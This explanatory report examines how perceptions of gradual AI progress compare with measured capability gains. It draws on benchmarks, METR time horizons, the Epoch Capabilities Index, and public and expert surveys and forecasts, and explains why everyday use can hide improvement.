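# How the public, the media and policymakers perceive gradual AI progress

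## What gradual AI progress is and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve mostly through a steady series of new versions, each somewhat better than the last. Researchers measure these gains with technical tests that few people outside the field see. Others form their impressions from sources such as chatbots they use at work, headlines and ministerial briefings. These impressions can underestimate or overestimate the measured progress, and governments base their decisions about AI partly on them.

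Much of the recent debate about this gap goes back to a TIME essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, which argued that progress had not stalled but had "become invisible to most people". In November 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had suggested that simply making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains, and many articles announced that AI had hit a wall. Lovely cited test scores as evidence of continued progress. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the best model of June 2023 barely beat chance, but by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had passed human experts. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks AI systems to fix real problems in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Lovely reasoned that most people would miss these gains because they don't do graduate-level science and instead see chatbots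 miscount the letters in "strawberry". He feared that the public and policymakers would tune out and be unprepared for dangerous systems.

This claim needs testing, and some parts of it have much better support than others. Lovely had plenty of evidence that scores were rising. He cited no survey of what the public had noticed, and relied on an inference from daily life and some headlines from the weeks around the launch of OpenAI's o3. The unpreparedness was a forecast. Even a close observer can misjudge the pace. In a companion post on his Substack, The Obsolete Newsletter, Lovely withdrew his June 2024 verdict that models had improved only marginally since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

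### Benchmarks and how they wear out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The set of frontier models changes quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, when allowed to use tools. No independent test has confirmed this figure.

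Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems all score about the same, near the top of what anyone achieves, so the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-placed models divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. On a 400-question test, scores of 95% and 92% for the two models give an index of 0.86, which counts as high saturation, while scores of 80% and 60% give 0.14, which counts as low.

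By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The ranking of the benchmarks is more robust than that count. The uncertainty term uses the square root of the number of questions to stop very large tests from dominating. With the full number, the index for the 95-against-92 test above would drop from 0.86 to 0.05. When Akhtar and colleagues made that switch across their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index also flags tests on which the leading models cluster at a low score, which the team calls stagnation.

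Saturation affects perception because scores on a saturated benchmark level off, although the models may still be improving. Anyone who follows a single famous benchmark will eventually see progress appear to stop.

### Two longer rulers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience attempt most of the tasks, and the times of their successful attempts set the task lengths. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success, which falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for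 a stricter standard.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI works unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it is not 50% on every task at the horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

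In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR put o3's horizon at around 110 minutes and reported that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, taken from The Information's account of METR's November 2026 update, and the horizon is given no more precisely than "about a week".

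The Epoch Capabilities Index works differently. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, stitches many benchmarks together into one score. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has a single underlying capability. The expected score follows an S-curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability is far below the difficulty scores near zero, and one whose capability is far above it scores near 100%. Because models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a statistical fit can estimate all these quantities together and put an easy benchmark from 2023 on the same scale as a hard one from 2026.

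The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record as of 11 November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, up from a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The score of 174 means nothing on its own, but the five-point gap is meaningful because five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

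### Small steps, fast change

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, by Epoch AI's count, the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described the jumps between leaders as "faster but smaller".

In a table Epoch AI compiled from its data of 1 September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude Fable 5, the leader in June 2026, scores 162.5. The lead changed 17 times over that span, so the average gain was about two points. Some gains were smaller, such as Claude 3 Opus's 0.3-point lead over GPT-4. The 90% error range for a single model is often wider than the average gain. GPT-5.5 Pro's, for example, runs from 159.0 to 164.9.

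The order at the top can depend on the date of the estimates. In the data behind the count of 17, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5, but the September estimates put Fable 5 ahead by 0.8. Epoch AI treats any increase as a change of leader and acknowledges that requiring statistical significance would moderately lengthen several of the leads. The count of 17 is therefore generous, but a stricter count would still show many small steps, and readers are often reasonable to be unimpressed by any single one.

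The steps still add up. If five index points always corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, an average two-point step would lengthen the tasks a model can handle by about a third, and the full rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5 would lengthen them about 150-fold. These figures only illustrate compounding, because the ratio held only roughly and only around the index's launch.

Direct measurements also show that AI progress since 2024 has been fast, even though it has been gradual, meaning it came in small steps. Epoch AI found that the index frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models spend extra computation working through a problem before answering. The trend for models without that feature was 6 points a year. On METR's measure, the horizon grows a little over threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months,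 and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

AI progress may also be speeding up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times that pace. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

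### Capability, adoption and effect

All of these measures concern capability, meaning what a system can do under stated conditions. They don't cover how many people use the system or how that use changes the economy or people's lives.

A recent security test illustrates the difference between capability, adoption and effect. Bogaart and colleagues described an offline experiment in which GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. This demonstrates a capability, but not whether criminals take up the technique (adoption) or whether more people lose data (effect). Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports evidence of adoption and effect under a separate heading, with data on whether growing cyber capabilities affect people's lives and a finding that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

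The length of task that AI can complete depends heavily on the conditions under which it is tested. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart, and forecasts built on it, greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can handle. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier than a benchmark. He reports that OpenAI's internal task horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would predict. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence about the trend, but it is the right kind because it comes from real work. It could also explain why someone might read that AI can do a week's work and then fail to get a usable afternoon's work out of it.

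METR's description of its tasks supports part of Naam's case. The tasks are self-contained, come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and can be scored automatically. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who already knows the code would often be quicker. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends there, but at very different absolute levels.

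### Where the rulers fail

A percentage point on a benchmark does not represent a fixed amount of capability. If 40 of a test's 200 problems depend on one technique, a model that learns it gains 20 points, while a model that improves broadly might gain only three. Scores can rank models, at least loosely, but a rise from 30% to 50% does not show that a system has gone a fifth of the way to any particular goal. The combined index reduces this problem but does not remove it. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, in which case the index overrates their models, and that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field.

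Human working time is a more natural unit, but test suites can run out of tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. It introduced a new suite with its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes those capabilities as "harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The May warning therefore applies to the old suite, but the underlying difficulty remains because timing large numbers of experts on jobs that last weeks is expensive.

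The update also revealed weaknesses that the older measurements had missed. When asked to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, the models produced none that the staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress is easiest both to measure and to train for where a computer can check the answer, so the available charts probably make AI as a whole look better than it is.

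### Four things "public perception" can mean

Lovely's word "invisible" covers several different states of mind, and evidence about one is often no evidence about the others.

Awareness is whether a person has noticed a development, such as the release of a new model or the fact that AI systems now repair software. Present-level belief is what the person thinks AI can do today. A person can easily have an accurate belief without awareness, or the reverse. An accountant who has never heard of Claude Fable 5.2 may have an accurate idea of what current models can do with a spreadsheet, because she uses a model for that work every day. Someone who follows launch announcements closely may know every model's name and still believe that all of them fail at arithmetic.

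Pace belief is how fast a person expects AI capabilities to grow. Someone can be right about the present level but badly wrong about pace if they assume that next year's step will resemble the last one they noticed. The articles about AI hitting a wall that Lovely complained about were claims about pace. Concern is how worried a person is about AI. It can rise after a frightening news story, or fall as the person gets used to AI, while their beliefs about capability stay the same.

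These measures can test beliefs about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving, but not concern about it. If a survey question names a task, a researcher can compare the answers with what models had been shown to do by the survey date. Beliefs about pace can be compared with the slope of the index or how quickly the time horizon doubles, though both are uncertain. Worrying about AI without knowing anything about benchmarks is not an error, and a poll that finds widespread worry does not show that the public has followed the progress.

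## What the public believes about AI's abilities, pace and dangers

Lovely inferred what the public had noticed from daily life and headlines, but pollsters have since asked people more directly. Their results support only part of his claim. Americans expect AI to improve more slowly than experts do, and more slowly than it has been improving. But they show little sign of underrating what AI can do today, and most of them say it is developing too fast.

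### What AI can do now

The fullest comparison comes from Anthropic's own research institute. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 10,980 US adults with those of 1,334 Anthropic employees, using surveys from August 2026. The questionnaire listed eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional. They had to consider only what was technically possible, not whether any employer would use AI that way.

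About a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study, one of the eight tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. The two groups' views of what AI can do now were closest on complex tasks like this.

The public can agree with people who build AI and still be wrong. An employee who says yes may be thinking of automated machine-learning experiments, while someone else may be thinking of a chatbot that writes a convincing report. Some later evidence also supports the majority who said AI could not yet do it. Models failed to design useful new evaluations for METR, which is only one part of a research project. If the quarter of adults who said yes were wrong, they overestimated AI, which is the opposite of the error Lovely described.

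Beliefs about what AI can do now also depend heavily on how a pollster describes the task. YouGov polled 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025. About 75% rated AI at least as good as humans at research, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. "Research" can mean looking up a fact or running a laboratory. The August 2026 survey described a complete project and set a professional standard, and only about a quarter of adults said AI could meet it. The two polls also differed in their samples and answer options, so wording may not explain the whole 50-point gap. But the gap is very unlikely to reflect a change of mind, since AI improved between the two polls.

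### How fast AI will improve

Adults and Anthropic employees disagree much more about what AI will be able to do in the future than about what it can do now. About a quarter of each group thought AI could already do the scientific study, but nine in ten employees and 38% of adults expect it to be able to by 2027. Similarly, 91% of employees and 39% of adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of adults said AI would never be able to do it, compared with no more than 2% of employees.

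The gap is just as wide when people consider their own jobs. On average, US workers expect AI to be able to do the work that fills 28% of their working hours by 2030, while Anthropic employees expect 75%. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* attributes some of this to US workers being more likely to have manual or service jobs, and to Anthropic employees having larger budgets for AI tools and often trying models before release. But occupation can't explain most of the gap. People in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do only 33% of their work, and the regular AI users among them expected only 40%.

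Even the public's lower expectations imply a big economic change. Sacher and colleagues used Anthropic's economic model to calculate the US growth rate in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for adults and 17.1% for employees, compared with actual growth of 2.2% the previous year. These rates depend on the model, as respondents didn't state them directly, and only 3,259 adults answered all the questions it needed.

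The adult sample has limits too. Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean account of the study, gives the details. The polling firm Morning Consult recruited the adults from an online panel that people choose to join, then weighted them to match the population by age, sex, race, education, region and income. Weighting can correct for having too few 70-year-olds, but not for differences between 70-year-olds who join online panels and those who don't. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of adults answered "don't know", and the reported percentages exclude them. If that range holds for the Nobel question, the 39% amounts to 31% to 34% of all adults. Employees had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

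Anthropic also benefits if people expect AI to become far more capable, because it sells AI models and was preparing to offer shares to the public, as Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reported. Many of its employees presumably chose to work at an AI company because they already expected rapid progress. The 39% is less vulnerable to these problems because an outside firm polled the public. The 91% shows what the employees who took part say they expect, but it is weak evidence about what will happen by 2030.

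TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access to models explained the gap, the two groups should also disagree about the present. This is a good argument against the simplest version of that explanation, but employees who see successive models may learn more about the rate of improvement than about the current level. Their financial interest could also affect their answers about the present and the future differently, because users can quickly expose exaggerated claims about today's models, while nobody can yet check a claim about 2030. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

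#### The expert panel

A better comparison group is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and policy specialists. The monthly surveys also cover members of the public and superforecasters (people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts).

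Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The same survey asked how long the 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026, and the groups nearly agreed. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Although the public nearly matched the experts on this eight-month forecast, it expected a time horizon less than three times as long to arrive seven years later than they did.

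Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the horizon reached three hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2037, it would double about once every seven years. The experts' medians imply a doubling roughly every three years. At the seven-month doubling time METR had measured for the 50% horizon, going from three hours to eight would take about ten months. These estimates are rough because the medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one person's view. Still, all three groups expected a sharp slowdown from the measured trend, and the public expected by far the sharpest.

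This pattern could reflect exponential-growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, or a considered belief that the trend can't last. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes, already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

The eight-hour question fits a wider pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reviewed 68 LEAP forecasts and found that the public agreed with experts on only 9% of those about capabilities. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The public therefore expected slower progress than experts did on about two-thirds of the capability forecasts and faster progress on about a quarter.

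The public sometimes predicts faster change than experts on economic questions too. LEAP asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. The public's median was 2031, a year before the experts' and two years before the superforecasters'. Loose wording may also encourage optimistic forecasts of AI progress. LEAP also asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of very hard mathematics problems. Someone who reads "assist" broadly could give a high probability without believing that AI is close to the level of a great mathematician.

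The highlights of the AI Index state that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. This gap is probably an error, because the 80% doesn't fit the LEAP panel's other answers. Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist about 4% of work at the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives his own forecast for 2027 as 12%, and he was bolder than most panellists on several other questions. A typical expert is unlikely to have expected 80% only three years later, so the gap shouldn't count as evidence that experts and the public disagree.

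#### The scenario question

LEAP's most contested result concerns three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

Critics objected that even the slow scenario included major advances. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours. Someone who expected less could choose only "slow". Critics also said that calling this scenario slow may have influenced people's sense of what normal progress would look like. The institute replied that the question asked which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covered anything slower.

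The second objection was that the question asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23% for the rapid scenario. Another expert might give the same answer for different reasons.

The institute accepted this objection and had changed its report by early December 2025. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the rapid scenario fits best. The problem doesn't affect LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores and time horizons, where panellists predict a measurable quantity or a date.

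### Forecasts and results

The public expects slower AI progress than experts do. Todd compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

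Todd's examples include FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 he forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The actual top score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof.

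There is reason to discount the verdict a little, because Todd scored his forecasts in October and many of them ran to the end of 2026. Scoring early finds underestimates first, since AI can beat a low forecast before the deadline but a high forecast can't fail until the deadline passes. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for frontier AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but it was still open when he wrote.

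The questions also overlap, because a model that gets better at reasoning will probably improve on mathematics, programming and long software tasks together. Three missed benchmarks therefore aren't three independent mistakes. Todd had also already argued publicly that AI might match human abilities by 2030, so he has a stake in the result, although he criticises his own forecasts too. He also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point.

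The institute's own data support Todd on benchmarks. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert forecast a top score of 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It also cited earlier work in which experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

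However, that test had only 15 problems, according to a note below the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, but earlier models had already solved three of those five between them, so only two were new. Todd gives a much higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025. Either score would put the experts' 14% far too low, but neither is a very precise measure of their error.

Some forecasters did well. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people had made in an AI Digest survey. The starting values in this table include OpenAI's o3 scores.

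| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
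| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, a little high on one and too low on two, with the largest error on Cybench. The AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were not a typical group of experts. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

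The AI Digest survey and LEAP can be compared directly on FrontierMath. The AI Digest group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, higher than the 32% Todd forecast for a year later, and Todd was more optimistic than most of LEAP's panel. People who already expected very rapid progress did better on this benchmark. This doesn't mean their views about 2030 are right. Within the AI Digest survey, people with longer timelines did about as well as those with shorter ones.

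Company leaders' optimistic forecasts are harder to score than Todd suggests. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recounts Elon Musk's late-2024 prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. How wrong he was depends on what "more intelligent" means. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert still put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, if it arrives before 2100, but LEAP's definition was demanding. The system had to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

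*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper on the website of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared American businesses' predictions of their own AI use with their actual use between 2023 and 2026. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their predictions. The evidence that people underestimate AI progress therefore doesn't extend to every effect of AI, and is strongest for benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue.

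### Why people who expect slow progress call it "too fast"

A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC seems to contradict all this. Of the US adults it surveyed between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and fewer than 10% said it was too slow (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

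The two results don't contradict each other, because LEAP respondents are asked for a date or a quantity, while "too fast" expresses concern. People who give that answer are comparing AI's pace with the pace they would like, and they aren't asked to estimate either. Someone can believe that AI will need until 2037 to do a day's software work reliably and still want it to slow down, because she thinks schools or courts will need longer than that to adapt.

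In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans a question that was closer to being about pace, and a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This counts against the strongest reading of Lovely's claim, since people can hardly be surprised by progress that is invisible to them. It is also compatible with people forecasting slow progress, because those who keep expecting too little will keep being surprised.

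The public's fears also have little to do with how quickly AI improves. In Anthropic's poll of late 2025, 64% worried about job losses, 56% about people losing the ability to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%. Today's systems could cause the first three harms without further improvement if enough people used them.

In most surveys, experts are less worried about AI than the public, even though they are more likely to believe it will become very capable, so concern does not simply follow from that belief. In 2024 surveys reported by the AI Index, the Pew Research Center polled 5,410 US adults and 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Among those experts, 73% thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care,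 the figures were 84% and 44%. LEAP found a similar but smaller difference in spring 2026, when 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the US to be positive.

There are exceptions. About two-thirds of both LEAP's experts and its public sample thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. And people who expect the fastest progress are more pessimistic about unemployment. IT之家 reports that most Anthropic employees expect US unemployment, which was 4.2% at the time, to exceed 12% by 2030, while most US workers expect it to be no higher than about 8%. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this relationship was almost equally strong in both groups. So beliefs about AI's capability can contribute to a specific fear, even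 though they don't determine a person's overall attitude.

Concern about AI also varies in depth. In the AP-NORC poll, 80% said it was extremely or very important for the US to keep AI under human control. But when pollsters ask people to name the country's most important problem without offering a list, few mention AI. About 0.6% named computers or technology at the end of 2025, less than a third of what the AI Digest's forecasters had expected. That was before the AI security incidents of summer 2026, and the share may have risen since. Still, a person can agree that AI is moving too fast and rank it well below prices or healthcare, so a politician who sees only the 64% could easily misjudge how much voters care.

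Party differences are similarly hard to determine. Anthropic reported that on most questions in its 2025 poll, AI did not heavily divide Americans along party lines. By September 2026, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The parties may have moved further apart between the polls, but the AP-NORC question is also much closer to asking whether the government should step in, where the parties would be most likely to disagree.

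### Awareness and concern over time

Concern about AI has grown, though not everywhere, and optimism has not always fallen as a result. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, said the US public was increasingly apprehensive about AI but willing to use it for daily chores. Quinnipiac found the same combination six months later, with AI use rising as opinions of AI worsened.

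International opinion is more mixed. In an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, 52% said AI products made them nervous, up two points in a year. Over the same period, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks rose from 55% to 59%. The AI Index, which compiles these results, notes that the participating countries have changed over time, so small changes in the global average deserve little weight.

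Expectations of AI's eventual importance have been much steadier, at least among the public. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technological importance. Level 7 means the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the public's average rose by only 0.07 levels, from 7.18 to 7.25, while the average rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

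This is some of the best evidence for Lovely's worry, because it follows the same people through nine months in which AI improved quickly. Forecasters raised their estimates, while the public barely raised theirs. But the question concerns AI's impact on society, which also depends on regulation and how widely people use AI, so someone could have noticed every new model and still seen no reason to change their answer.

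Awareness is the least studied of these states of mind. Ipsos asks people whether they have a good understanding of what AI is. Over half say they do, and that share has stayed much the same since 2022, even though the systems have changed enormously. People may have kept up, or they may feel just as well informed while their picture of AI is out of date. A pollster could test this by listing some things AI systems can now do and some they can't, and asking people which are which. Repeating the test each year with new examples would show how long news of a capability takes to reach people.

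### Did events raise expectations in September 2026?

Morning Consult repeated Anthropic's questions in a survey of 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September 2026. The share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, as NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* also reported.

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Suppose that only half of each sample answered the question and that a fifth of those people said "don't know". That would leave about 4,390 usable answers in August and 3,045 in September. If both were random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be:

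1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 4,390 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 3,045) ≈ 0.023

That is 2.3 percentage points, or perhaps 3 after allowing for the effect of weighting. A rise of five points is larger than either.

But neither sample was random, and the people who chose to take part in September may have differed in ways that weighting doesn't correct. The percentages also leave out people who answered "don't know", so the figure could rise without anybody becoming more optimistic if more doubters chose that answer. This question also showed the largest change in the survey, and the largest of many changes is usually partly due to luck. The growth rate implied by the median adult's answers rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%.

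Events in September might have contributed to the rise. On 10 September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described confusion and fear spreading through politics and business after people inside Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity within the decade. That might well increase concern, but it is less obvious why it would make people expect a great scientific discovery. OpenAI's claim that month to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem is a more plausible cause. It could explain the rise only if many respondents had heard about it before they answered, and nothing in the survey indicates that they were asked.

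The rise may be real, but these two surveys aren't enough to link it to any event. Interviewing the same people twice and asking what AI news they had seen would be a much better test. Anthropic could also run a cheaper check on data it already has. Morning Consult collected a separate sample on each of eight days in August, and comparing the Nobel figure across those days would show how much it moves in an ordinary week.

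## Why everyday use hides improvement

People who use AI regularly see directly how good it is, but only on the tasks they give it and with the model they have. A new model can be far more capable without making much difference to them. This could explain some of the expectations of slow progress that pollsters find, but not all of them, since many adults hardly use AI, and people who do use it sometimes overestimate how much it helps.

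### Tasks that AI already does well

Suppose an older model has a 50% time horizon of one hour and a newer one has a horizon of eight hours. A simplified version of the curve that METR fits to its results gives each model's chance of completing a task:

chance of success = h / (h + t)

On an email that takes a skilled person three minutes, an older model succeeds 95% of the time and a newer one 99%. On a programming task that takes a skilled person eight hours, the older model succeeds 11% of the time and the newer one 50%, which means the newer model's 50% time horizon is eight hours.

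Someone who asks for 20 emails a week would get about one bad draft a week from the older model and one every eight weeks from the newer one. She may or may not notice that she edits less. A programmer who gave each model four day-long tasks could expect the newer one to finish two, while the older one would probably finish none. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks rather than emails, so the exact numbers mean little. But the same eightfold improvement would be far easier to see in the programmer's work than in the emails.

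Once an email is good enough to send, a better model can't improve it much. A person who uses AI only for tasks like this will see little further improvement, like someone following a saturated benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), in 2022 frontier models could reliably complete tasks that would take an expert about one minute, and by January 2026 they could do so for tasks that would take more than 30 minutes. Someone who asks only for work that would take an expert a few minutes could have noticed the early part of this improvement but not the rest.

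Users also miss gains in work they never do. Axios contrasted a typical manager, who has little time to experiment and uses AI mainly for searches, emails and presentations, with an Anthropic employee who watches it improve all day. The manager is illustrative, but survey data suggest that many workers resemble her. In July 2026, Epoch AI and Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans whether AI had taken over all or nearly all of any task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Only one in five said yes for at least one of ten listed tasks, most often data analysis (7.1%). The question leaves out work that people used to do themselves, so it understates how many have seen AI do something substantial.

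### Weaker models and light use

Users can also miss a gain because they don't have the better model or never switch it on. Before GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT users had to switch to a reasoning model by hand, as 9to5Mac (2025) explained. GPT-5 was designed to choose the right approach automatically. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post quoted by Dataconomy (2025) that the share of users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan.

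Fast Company (2025) wrote that just 1% of non-paying users had queried a reasoning model before GPT-5, but Altman's post gave the share who did so on a given day. The daily share of 7% for subscribers could mean that a small group used reasoning models every day, or that every subscriber used one about twice a month. Either way, most people who used ChatGPT on a given day used only the faster, weaker models, and everyday use probably shapes opinions more than occasional experiments do.

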